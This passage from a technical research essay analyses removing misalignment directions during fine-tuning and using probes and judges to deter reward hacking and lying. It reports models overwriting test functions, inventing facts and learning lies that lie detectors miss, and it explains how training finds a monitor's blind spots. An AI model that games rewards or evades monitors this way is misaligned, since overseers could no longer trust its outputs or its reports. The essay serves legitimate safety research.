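Suppose that the true direction v runs between the average activations of two classes, such as sycophantic and honest answers. Let the averages be a distance Δ apart. Let individual activations scatter around their class average with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, equally and independently, and let there be n examples per class. The angle θ between v̂ and v follows in four steps:

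1. Each estimated average has a random error with variance σ²/n in every dimension.
2. The difference between the two averages has an error with variance 2σ²/n in every dimension, so the error's squared length is about 2dσ²/n.
3. In a space with many dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is about Δ² + 2dσ²/n.
4. The cosine of θ is the true length, Δ, divided by the length of the estimate.

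Squaring gives

cos²θ ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + 2dσ²/n)

Each extra dimension adds noise but no signal, so wide models need more examples. The table uses d = 4,096 and Δ/σ = 4, so the classes are four standard deviations apart along the true direction. Removing v̂ leaves a part of v with length sin θ.

| Examples per class | cos²θ | θ | AUROC along v̂ | Left after removal (sin θ) | AUROC of the best new probe after removal |
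|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 66° | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 36° | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 13° | 0.997 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The AUROC columns use the earlier formula, with d′ equal to 4 cos θ before removal and 4 sin θ after it. With 1,000 examples per class, v̂ detects the trait almost as well as the true direction, which has an AUROC of 0.998. But removing v̂ leaves enough of the trait for a new probe to reach an AUROC of 0.95. Removing a direction that detects a trait very well can therefore leave much of the trait behind, and a probe's accuracy is a weak guide to θ. The sycophancy probe was 94% accurate on test examples, and in the example tabulated here, a direction 36° away from the true one is 95% accurate.

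Real activations can be easier to work with. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, estimated directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, which also has 4,096 dimensions. For most behaviours, a direction from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. The 500 pairs included the 100, so even pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.45. Corrected for this overlap under the same assumptions, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a cos²θ of about 0.76, far better than the 0.16 in the table. Each pair combined one question with two opposite answers, so much of the scatter cancelled out. Real scatter is also probably concentrated in far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

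More examples reduce only the random part of the error. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained on only one of their datasets learned to treat any agreement as sycophancy. More examples of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. They added questions on which the user was sometimes right, and labelled agreement with a correct user as not sycophantic. The estimation method can also introduce errors. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which adding one fixed vector turns every negative example into a positive one. The difference of means recovers that vector, but other common estimators often don't.

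There may be no single true direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, estimated misalignment directions from between 38 and 177 misaligned responses. Estimates from two halves of the same responses agreed almost perfectly, with a corrected reliability of 0.98. But when they repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, the directions had cosines of only 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. A developer who measured only sampling error would have greatly underestimated how much the direction could change in the next run.

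### What training can do with the remainder

For a short run, the loss of protection shrinks smoothly as the estimated direction v̂ gets closer to the true direction v. If the data push the model along v while v̂ is removed, then to a first approximation each update moves the model along v by sin²θ times as much as it would have without the removal, where θ is the angle between v and v̂. That is 34% as much with 1,000 examples per class and 5% with 10,000.

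The more pessimistic reading is that training will amplify whatever signal the penalty leaves. If moving along this remainder still lowers the loss, a longer run can make up for the smaller steps. In this simple linear analysis, the run needs about 3 times as many updates with 1,000 examples per class and 20 times as many with 10,000. Later layers could also restore the signal to its original strength by multiplying the remainder by 1.7 or 4.5, respectively. The two readings are the same for early training but differ about where it ends. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can fit the data in some other way before the remainder grows.

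A penalty on v̂·h has the same weakness, because it doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to v̂. Raising λ penalizes movement along v̂ more heavily but still leaves perpendicular movement unpenalized. Losses that pull activations toward brain recordings are also affected by errors in those recordings.

Preventative steering should be less sensitive to the angle in one respect, because an added vector of the right length supplies cos θ of the shift that the data favour, which is still 81% at 36°. However, at that angle the vector also adds an unrelated component 58% as long as the shift. The model may learn to cancel this component, and the cancellation would stay in the weights after developers stop adding the vector. This follows from the geometry, and the experiments below did not test it.

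### What happened when the direction changed

Most experiments include a random direction as a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to v, so the control shows what happens when θ is about 90°.

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They removed an estimated misalignment direction from the late layers during training, then tested the model without the removal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed several directions at once from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find them, Nadaf ran the original model on identical responses after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and compared the activations. Because the responses were identical,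 differences in content could not add noise.

Drake and Eberstadt also reversed the sign of the steering, subtracting the misalignment direction while training all of a model's weights on bad medical advice. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Experiment | No intervention | Estimated direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, 32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
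| Removal, 14B (Nadaf) | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subtraction, 7B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Subtraction, 32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The effect of removal clearly depended on the direction removed. The 32B model mostly kept the narrow skill, with 8.0% of its code insecure, compared with 10.4% in the random control. Nadaf's model stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so the perfect score may mean only that it could no longer represent a bad character. Nadaf also found that removing the same directions from the weight gradients instead of the activations had almost no effect, leaving misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without removal.

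Subtracting the vector made matters worse. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this increased the pressure to learn the direction, and that the model overcompensated. This is consistent with preventative steering, in which adding the vector relieves that pressure. A sign error would therefore cause harm as well as waste the intervention.

There is a little evidence about directions that are related to the right one but not close to it. Drake and Eberstadt took a model that had learned bad medical advice and removed directions while it generated answers. Removing its own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code had no such effect. The two directions had a cosine of 0.27 after a correction for uneven scatter, so we would expect little benefit if the benefit changed smoothly with the cosine.

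*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, also trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. A random control would not have revealed this risk, because a random direction is unlikely to match anything the model uses. A plausible but wrong direction may carry something useful, such as part of the model's ordinary good behaviour.

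Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied which latents they penalized, how many, and the penalty weight λ. Without the penalty, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. With λ at 1,000 the rate was 21%, and at 100,000 it was 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing more latents reduced misalignment further, while penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only by how much they had changed, had little or only partial effect.

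These results came from a single pass over the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether the layers after the penalized one had learned to work around the penalty. Freezing those layers didn't prevent misalignment from returning, but replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's did. A new search of the same layer found other latents that could produce misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept the misalignment rate lower. This supports the pessimistic reading, although the 20 latents were an incomplete set rather than a noisy estimate of one direction.

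According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues also tried a soft penalty on a trait's direction, but the model learned the trait along other directions. Nadaf instead removed several directions, and the removal held up through a second pass. That could be because removal is stricter than a penalty or because it covered more of the trait. The comparison is hard to interpret because the model also lost the narrow task.

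None of these experiments measured how the outcome of training changes over the full range of θ. They compared a good estimate with a perpendicular, reversed or loosely related direction, and left out angles from about 10° to 60°, where most practical errors probably lie. Filling this gap would require rotating a well-tested direction by known angles and repeating the same training at each angle, with runs long enough to show whether the remainder grows.

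## How good a detector must be when bad behaviour pays

Developers can penalise finished responses without finding the right direction in a model's activations, but the penalty has to outweigh whatever the model gains by misbehaving. A J just above 0 was enough for the noisy answer checkers, but it may therefore be too low here.

### The break-even point

Let R_b be the average reward for bad behaviour before any penalty, R_g the average reward for good behaviour, and λ the penalty for each flag. After penalties, bad behaviour earns R_b − λ·TPR on average and good behaviour earns R_g − λ·FPR. Good behaviour earns more when λ(TPR − FPR) is greater than R_b − R_g, which means

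J > (R_b − R_g) / λ

The difference R_b − R_g is the temptation. When it is positive, a detector can be better than chance and still not good enough. Doubling the penalty halves the required J, but if the penalty is smaller than the temptation, the required J is above 1, which even a perfect detector can't reach.

Wong and colleagues built a coding task in which all of these quantities are known. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems for 400 updates of 256 responses each. A response earns 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The task has a loophole that lets the model overwrite the function that runs the tests. A response that does this without solving the problem is a hack, and it earns the full 3.5. They ran every setting ten times, each with a different random seed and therefore a different problem order. With no detector,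 the model learned to hack in all ten runs.

A model that attempts the problems honestly, always writes code that compiles, and solves a share s of them earns 0.5 + 3s, so the temptation is 3(1 − s). The standard penalty was 3.0, which makes the break-even J equal to 1 − s. If the model solves 35% of the problems, roughly the rate when hacking began, J must be above 0.65.

Wong and colleagues compared the expected rewards for hacks and honest attempts, using a detector that is 90% accurate on both. A hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the penalty for false alarms on all honest attempts, including failed ones. The results are very different for less accurate detectors.

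| Accuracy | J | Expected reward for hacking | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 |

GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the break-even J depends on the solve rate for that problem rather than the average across problems. On a problem that the model never solves, s is 0 and the break-even J is 1, so hacking remains the better choice if the detector makes any mistakes. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, December 2025), the first version of the study, describes a run in which this happened. The detector had 90% accuracy, and hacks earned an average of 0.8 while most failed attempts earned 0.5. By about step 100, hacks made up 20% of the responses. According to the post, a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1. The formula gives a minimum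 penalty of 3.75 for these problems.

Easier problems should lower the required J, since they raise s. Wong and colleagues tried training sets on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems, giving break-even J values of 0.80, 0.62 and 0.51. Runs on easier sets did hack less often, with and without a detector. But the formula can't explain why, without a detector, only 60% of runs on the easiest set hacked. With no penalty, hacking has a higher expected reward than answering honestly on any problem that the model sometimes fails. The other runs presumably didn't hack because honest answers earned enough reward to keep the few early hacks from spreading. Extending the runs to 800 updates made little difference.

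### What a larger penalty buys and what it costs

The table shows the break-even J in the coding task for several penalty sizes, and the average penalty an honest attempt receives from false alarms when the FPR is 10%.

| Penalty λ | Break-even J, no problems solved | 20% solved | 35% solved | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
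| 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6. The smallest did nothing to stop hacking because, as the first row shows, no detector could have made a penalty that small work. They observed that when penalties were light or rare, the model kept hacking and incurred the penalties.

The cost in the last column matters because the model has a third option. It can write code that compiles, solves nothing and rarely triggers the detector, for a reward of 0.5. An honest attempt is worth more than this only if 3s is greater than λ·FPR. So λ has to be above 3(1 − s)/J to deter hacking, and below 3s/FPR to keep honest work worthwhile. Both are possible at once only if

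FPR / TPR < s

Their standard probe, for example, was trained on general examples of deception. On validation responses from the coding task, it flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of other responses. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.19, so the model has to solve at least 19% of the problems for any penalty to work. It initially solved about 20%, so only penalties between 5.8 and 6.3 would work. At a solve rate of 35%, the range widens to between 4.7 and 10.9. The standard penalty of 3 was too small in both cases.

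Changing the threshold doesn't remove the conflict. A looser threshold caught 88% of hacks but flagged 39.7% of other responses, so the model would have to solve 45% of the problems. A stricter threshold caught 13% of hacks and flagged 0.8% of other responses. The ratio of false-positive rate to catch rate was then only 0.06, but if the model solved 20% of the problems, the penalty would have to be about 20, more than six times the reward for a correct answer.

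The third option occurred in 12 of 670 runs, most of which involved a detector. Wong and colleagues call these runs degenerate, meaning that correct answers fell below half of the untrained model's rate without hacking taking over. In a typical case, the detector penalized most of the answers in a group, so the few useless answers it did not penalize scored higher than the rest.

The break-even point determines which behaviour earns more once both are common, but not whether a model will learn to hack in the first place. In the December experiments, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses, or about one response every four updates. If the detector flags the first few hacks, hacking may never spread. That could be why hacking went above 20% in only one of the December runs with a penalty. That run used a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, while the runs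 at 70% accuracy, well below break-even, stayed under 20%.

### Random mistakes against patterned ones

The main experiment in the November 2026 version compared real detectors with simulated ones. The simulated detectors gave the true labels with random flips, at accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The real detectors were the deception probe and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. The judge read a description of the task and a general account of reward hacking, then scored each response from 0 to 10.

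In most runs with either real detector, the model still learned to hack. Coding performance ended slightly above the untrained model's with the judge and slightly below it with the probe, both far below that of a model trained without the loophole. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that whether a detector's errors are uncorrelated and robust to training matters more than its accuracy before training.

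Accuracy makes this comparison look cleaner than it is, though. The validation results allow one to calculate J for each detector.

| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Deception probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 85% | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
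| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 87% | 84% | 11.1% | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 92% | 87% | 4.7% | 0.82 |

The probe was more accurate than the simulated 70% detector but had almost the same J, so one would expect the two to do about equally well even if their errors were of the same kind. Its J was also far below the break-even point of 0.65. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about patterned errors. The Qwen judge is better evidence because its J of 0.64 was close to break-even and well above the simulated detector's 0.40, yet it did no better than that detector.

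Comparing the judges also supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion. The Qwen and GLM judges were almost identical before training, but models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against Qwen solved 12.7%. On the first three seeds, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges, which played no part in those runs, lost 30% to 34% on the same responses. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen and hurt GLM. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy, though four judges are too few to establish a rule.

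Gupta and Joshi found a similarly loose relationship between a judge's accuracy and its effect on the model. In one study of answer checking, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, a much more accurate checker added only 0.8 points when researchers used it as the reward.

The pattern of the detector's errors matters when there are several kinds of hack. If the detector flags kind k at a rate TPR_k, that kind earns R_b − λ·TPR_k, so training favours the kind with the lowest rate. Good behaviour must earn more than that kind, so the average TPR over all kinds is too optimistic. The average is enough when errors are random, because every kind then has the same TPR.

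Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested an extreme case, a detector that always caught one kind of hack and never the others. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three main kinds of hack. At the start, 4.7% of responses were hacks and 2.0% were of the detectable kind, so the detector caught about 43% of hacks, with no false alarms. Penalising flagged responses eliminated the detectable kind, but by the end the model was using one of the others in about 26% of its responses. The size of the penalty, λ, made little difference because the penalty never applied to hacks the detector missed.

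A detector that makes fewer errors can train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues used an arithmetic checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When they made it stricter by accepting such answers only above the right one, or only below it, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for the model OLMo3-7B. Their explanation is that one-sided errors teach the model to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides only stop it from becoming more precise.

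### From three runs to ten

The December version was more encouraging about probes. It used the same model and loophole, with three runs of 200 updates per setting. With no detector, the trained models hacked in 79% of test responses. Using a probe with 80% accuracy during training as a penalty reduced this to 0%, and none of the three runs learned to hack. The simulated 90% detector did worse. One of its runs hacked, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The post suggests that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking.

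Most runs ended either clean or with 40–60% hacking, so the average of 15% came almost entirely from a single run. If each run has a one-in-three chance of breaking out into hacking, three runs will all stay clean 30% of the time. At 95% confidence, three clean runs rule out only breakout rates above 63%. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26%, which is still far from showing that a method is safe.

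Perfect labels are the clearest example of what the small sample missed. In December, Wong, Engels and Nanda used the true labels to discard every hack and measured 0.9% hacking after training. In November, four of ten runs with the same method developed hacking. If the true rate of such runs is 40%, three runs will all avoid hacking about 22% of the time. The November runs were also twice as long, so the extra seeds may not explain the whole difference.

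The ranking of real and simulated detectors reversed between the two versions, which differed in more than the number of runs. The December probe was trained on examples of hacking on the same kind of task, while the standard November probe was trained on general deception data. The November study also tested a probe trained on hacks from three of its own unmonitored runs. That probe's J in validation was about 0.87, well above break-even, and it suppressed hacking both when Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs and on seven new seeds. The December finding that a probe can work therefore still holds, provided that developers already have examples of the hack.

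Even so, hacking rates alone would not have shown a change in how well these probes worked. Wong and colleagues ran each probe on the same responses, first with the original model's activations and then with the trained model's, and measured the change in its average score. The change was 0.0 on the three repeated runs and −0.32 on the new seeds. For the deception probe it was −0.24.

The overall claims also changed from version to version. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a two-task version presented at ICLR 2026, reports that its best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Wong and colleagues say in the abstract of their ICML 2026 version that better designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0% on two further tasks. In the November text, they claim that only some methods returned hacking to the untrained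 model's rate, and add that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

### Penalties, graded penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues tested a fixed penalty for each flag. They also tested graded penalties, which are proportional to the detector's score, and screening, which drops flagged responses from the update.

For a graded penalty λψ, where ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, the break-even condition has the same form, with J replaced by the difference between the average scores of bad and good responses. This difference equals the average of J over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so it can't exceed J at the best threshold. With the same λ, a graded penalty therefore deters hacking no more than the best threshold does, at least in expectation.

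A threshold leaves two honest answers unpenalised if both score below it, but a graded penalty also gives more reward to the one with the lower score. The detector therefore influences every comparison between answers, even when none of them involves cheating. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, 40% of runs with a graded probe penalty at twice the usual weight became degenerate. In degenerate runs with probes, the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.62.

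They summarized the strength of all these variants as the average penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Hacking is still rare then, so most of the penalty comes from false alarms. Stronger signals went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also with larger drops in the probe's score for the same text (−0.24). One run with a very sensitive probe shows both effects. The probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them wrongly, and the model never learned to hack. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, and its TPR on a stored set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would probably have missed many hacks if the model had started to hack later.

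Screening works differently because a flagged hack gets neither a reward nor a penalty. A hack that the detector misses keeps its full 3.5, the highest reward available, so it is reinforced whenever other answers in the group get less, and no penalty offsets this. Screening with a TPR of 90% prevents nine in ten of these reinforcements, but hacking does not become a losing strategy at any J below 1.

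The December results fit this account. Hacking went above 20% in four runs with screening and in one with a penalty. With a judge that caught 85–95% of hacks but was only about 50% accurate overall, the model learned to hack in two of three screening runs, while the penalty still gave some protection. Screening did less damage to coding performance, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties at the same detector accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). A false alarm under screening only wastes data, whereas a false alarm under a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever the innocent response contained. Too many false alarms can still make screening dangerous. In one run, the probe screened out more than half of the responses, and the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

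Perfect screening failed in November because the labels didn't count a response as a hack if it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. Those responses stayed in the batch and earned full reward, so overwriting the tests became more common, and hacking followed. A penalty based on the same labels reduces the reward for overwriting the tests whenever the solution is wrong.

When probes were used for screening, their scores for the same text didn't fall during training, which was the one clear advantage of screening. In some of these runs, the model still learned to hack, using responses that the probe would have missed from the start. Because the scores didn't fall, Wong and colleagues recommend screening with probes and setting the threshold low enough to catch near-misses as well as hacks. They found no benefit from screening with judges.

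Ward and colleagues propose a method that leaves the reward unchanged. They add two small sets of parameters to the model and let flagged responses update only one of them, which they remove after training. Because a flag doesn't lower the reward, avoiding one earns the model no extra reward. In the arithmetic task, this method cut hacking of every kind to nearly zero, although the detector recognized only one kind, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The same architecture trained without the detector still hacked in about 22% of responses, so the flags contributed to the reduction.

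### Two other tasks

In Wong and colleagues' medical task, the model answers patients' questions, and the prompt suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half of the time. The model earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. It initially got about 25% of the questions right, so when the suggestion is wrong, honest answers earn about 0.25 on average and agreeing with the suggestion earns 0.5. With a penalty of 1.0, the break-even J is therefore about 0.25. The probe's J was 0.08 and the judge's was 0.11, both below break-even. The probe had no effect, as expected, but the judge reduced the behaviour somewhat.

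Wong and colleagues then lowered the detectors' thresholds and used easier questions, of which the model initially got 56% right. They also used the probe for screening instead of as a penalty and replaced the judge with a more capable one. The rate of agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and didn't change with the judge. The easier questions probably helped a great deal, because honest answers then earned an average reward of 0.56 and the detectors no longer had to offset a higher reward for using the loophole.

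The third task was to write short biographies of famous people. The reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent them. Without a detector, 11% of its claims were supported by the end of training, compared with 49% when the reward was balanced. The best judge raised the share to 32% and cut the hacking rate by 86.2 points, but the best probe cut the hacking rate by only 9 points. In validation, that probe caught 68% of hacks and flagged 32% of other responses, for a J of 0.36. It caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. If its false positive rate stayed the same, its J fell to about zero.

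## Why the loss can be sudden or gradual

A detector that is slightly too weak can make a model slightly less honest or make it lie almost all the time. Cundy and Gleave saw both outcomes with the same probe, depending on the training algorithm.

### The experiment

Cundy and Gleave asked whether cheap labelling becomes safe when expensive labellers review the responses that a lie detector flags. They call this arrangement SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). They assume that cheap labellers prefer lies they don't notice, while expensive labellers prefer the truth.

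The researchers used several large language models to write DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains a list of facts for the assistant, including at least one awkward fact, then a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

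The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a logistic-regression probe on 5% of the pairs, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.993. Choose a threshold that gives the desired TPR.
2. Run the probe on another 58,500 pairs and assign rewards: 2 for a lie that it misses, 1 for a truthful answer, whether flagged or not, and −1 for a lie that it flags.
3. Convert the rewards into preferences. The lie wins with probability e^L / (e^L + e^T), where L is its reward and T is the reward for the truthful answer.
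4. Fine-tune the model briefly on the preferred answers. Then either train it on the pairs with DPO, or train a reward model on them and use GRPO to maximize that model's score.
5. Generate answers to new questions and have GPT-4o judge whether they are deceptive.

No human labellers took part; the rewards in step 2 stand in for their judgements.

The paper makes a small mistake about step 3. It correctly gives a missed lie a 73% chance of beating the truth, but its 5% figure for a flagged lie is wrong. A flagged lie earns −1 and the truth earns 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. A gap of 3, the difference between a missed lie and a flagged one, would give 5%, which may explain the error. The correct figure appears in *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where both authors work, and in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*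 (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote.

### The two curves

Cundy and Gleave repeated the training with the threshold set at different TPRs. Under GRPO, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers when the TPR was below roughly 70–75%, and in fewer than 25% when it was above 80%. This turning point is approximate, and an appendix puts it nearer 60%. Under DPO, lying increased smoothly as the TPR fell. It stayed below 25% at TPRs a developer might realistically use, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65%.

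They examined three of the trained models more closely, using 100 questions. The last column below gives the expected share of training pairs whose labels favour the lie, calculated with the corrected 12%.

| Method | TPR during labelling | Lies after training | Labels favouring the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | 38% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | 23% |

Before any training, the model lied about 22% of the time, so the first and third models became more honest. The second learned to lie almost always, even though the labels favoured the truth in 62% of its training pairs.

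### Why lying paid at twice the expected TPR

Suppose that the detector misses lies at random. A lie then earns −1 with a probability equal to the TPR and 2 otherwise, which averages

2 − 3·TPR

A truthful answer always earns 1, so lying earns more on average only if the TPR is below one third. Cundy and Gleave give the average reward for lying but don't derive this threshold from it. The general break-even formula gives the same threshold for a temptation of 1, a penalty of 3 and no penalty for false alarms. Calculating from the preference labels gives a similar threshold, with lies preferred more than half of the time only when the TPR is below 38%.

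Under GRPO, lying took over at about twice that TPR. At a TPR of 70%, a random lie earns an average reward of −0.1, far less than the truth earns.

The gap makes sense if the detector misses some kinds of lie more often than others. As with different kinds of hack, the result then depends on the catch rate for the kind of lie the model settles on, not the average. Those lies have to escape detection more than two thirds of the time, and the table shows how far that is above the average escape rate. These figures also follow from Cundy and Gleave's rewards but aren't in their paper.

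| Overall TPR | Average reward for a random lie | Required escape rate, relative to the average lie |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 57% | 0.29 | 1.6 times |
| 70% | −0.10 | 2.2 times |
| 80% | −0.40 | 3.3 times |
| 90% | −0.70 | 6.7 times |
| 95% | −0.85 | 13 times |
| 99% | −0.97 | 67 times |

At a TPR of 70%, the model needs only a kind of lie that escapes detection moderately more often than the average lie. At 95%, it needs a kind that escapes 13 times as often as the average lie, and it has few examples from which to learn what such lies have in common.

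The trained models' behaviour supports this explanation. After training, the GRPO models' lies were almost always missed by the detector used for their labels. If misses were random, a detector with a TPR of 57% would still have caught 57% of them. Cundy and Gleave also tested the probe by hand on one question. It detected lies in unfamiliar styles and in another language, but its score depended partly on wording, and one false answer they wrote scored only 0.07.

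Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their detector mostly missed lies that Llama models told without being instructed to deceive. For the 8-billion-parameter model, these spontaneous lies made up 271 of the 2,979 lies in the test set. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of the spontaneous ones. Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie caught at that rate earns an average of 1.73. A detector that caught every instructed lie but only 9% of spontaneous ones would have an overall TPR of about 92% and still leave a strong incentive to lie in this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that the spontaneous lies were subtle and that several disclosed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Some of the misses may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

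GRPO is well suited to finding lies that the detector usually misses, because Cundy and Gleave's runs sampled 150,000 answers, eight at a time, and reinforced whichever scored best. As these lies became more common, the detector caught a smaller share of the model's current lies, and lying earned even more reward. DPO trains on only one prewritten lie per question. The model can learn that lies win more often when the TPR is low, but it gets much less information about which features help a lie escape detection.

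Random spot checks would leave no pattern to find. Cundy and Gleave compared the two approaches on paper. With lies in half of the responses, a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% needs 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 responses, including those used to train it. Spending the same labels on randomly chosen responses would catch 45.5% of lies, which is above one third, so lying wouldn't pay. (They report an average reward of −0.29 for a lie under random checks, but their formula gives 0.64. Both are below 1.)

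The detector has a clear advantage when lies are rare. If 10% of responses are lies and developers use a cheaper probe, the budget is 18,000 labels. Random checks would then catch 15% of lies, and lying would earn 1.55, while the probe would still catch 80%. But that advantage depends on the model not learning which lies the probe misses. Random checks don't have this weakness, which fits Wong and colleagues' finding that simulated detectors with random errors held up well during training.

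### What the KL penalty does

Patterned misses explain why lying took over at such a high TPR, but they aren't needed to explain why the change was abrupt. For that, consider what training with a KL penalty of weight β is trying to reach. It is a standard result that, at the optimum,

odds of lying = (reference model's odds of lying) × e^(g/β)

where g is the reward for a lie minus the reward for the truth. If misses are random and every lie earns the average, g is 1 − 3·TPR. Take a reference model that lies 22% of the time, as the untrained Llama model did. With β at 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's usual value, the share of lies falls from 90% to 10% as the TPR rises from 22% to 36%. With β at 0.01, the same fall takes only 1.5 percentage points of TPR. With β at 0.5, the share is never above 68%, and it declines gradually.

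At the opposite extreme, the reward model recognizes every lie the detector missed, so missed lies have a g of 1 at any TPR. The table shows the TPR at which half of the answers would be lies in each case. Like the figures in the previous paragraph, these values are calculated from the formula rather than reported in the paper, and they assume that training runs long enough to reach the optimum.

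| β | Misses are random | Reward model recognizes every miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31% | above 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 52% |

The observed turning point of 60–75% at a β of 0.1 lies between the extremes, as expected if the reward model recognizes some of the misses. A stronger penalty lowers the TPR needed for honesty in both columns, and lowers it most when the reward model is good.

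Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty strength β at two detector true positive rates (TPRs). At a TPR of about 68%, β had a large effect. With β below 0.05, roughly 90% of answers were lies that escaped the detector, and the weakest penalties also made the answers repetitive. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, the share of lies fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as β rose from 0 to 0.5.

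At a TPR of about 91%, β made much less difference, and the model stayed mostly honest. The penalty can't be the main reason, because with β at 0.1, a missed lie's odds relative to the truth could rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is more than enough for rare lies to become dominant. Cundy and Gleave suggest instead that the reward model didn't learn to recognize the few lies the detector had missed. If so, the protection at high TPRs depends on a weakness in the reward model, and a better reward model could remove that protection.

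### Why a better reward model led to more lying

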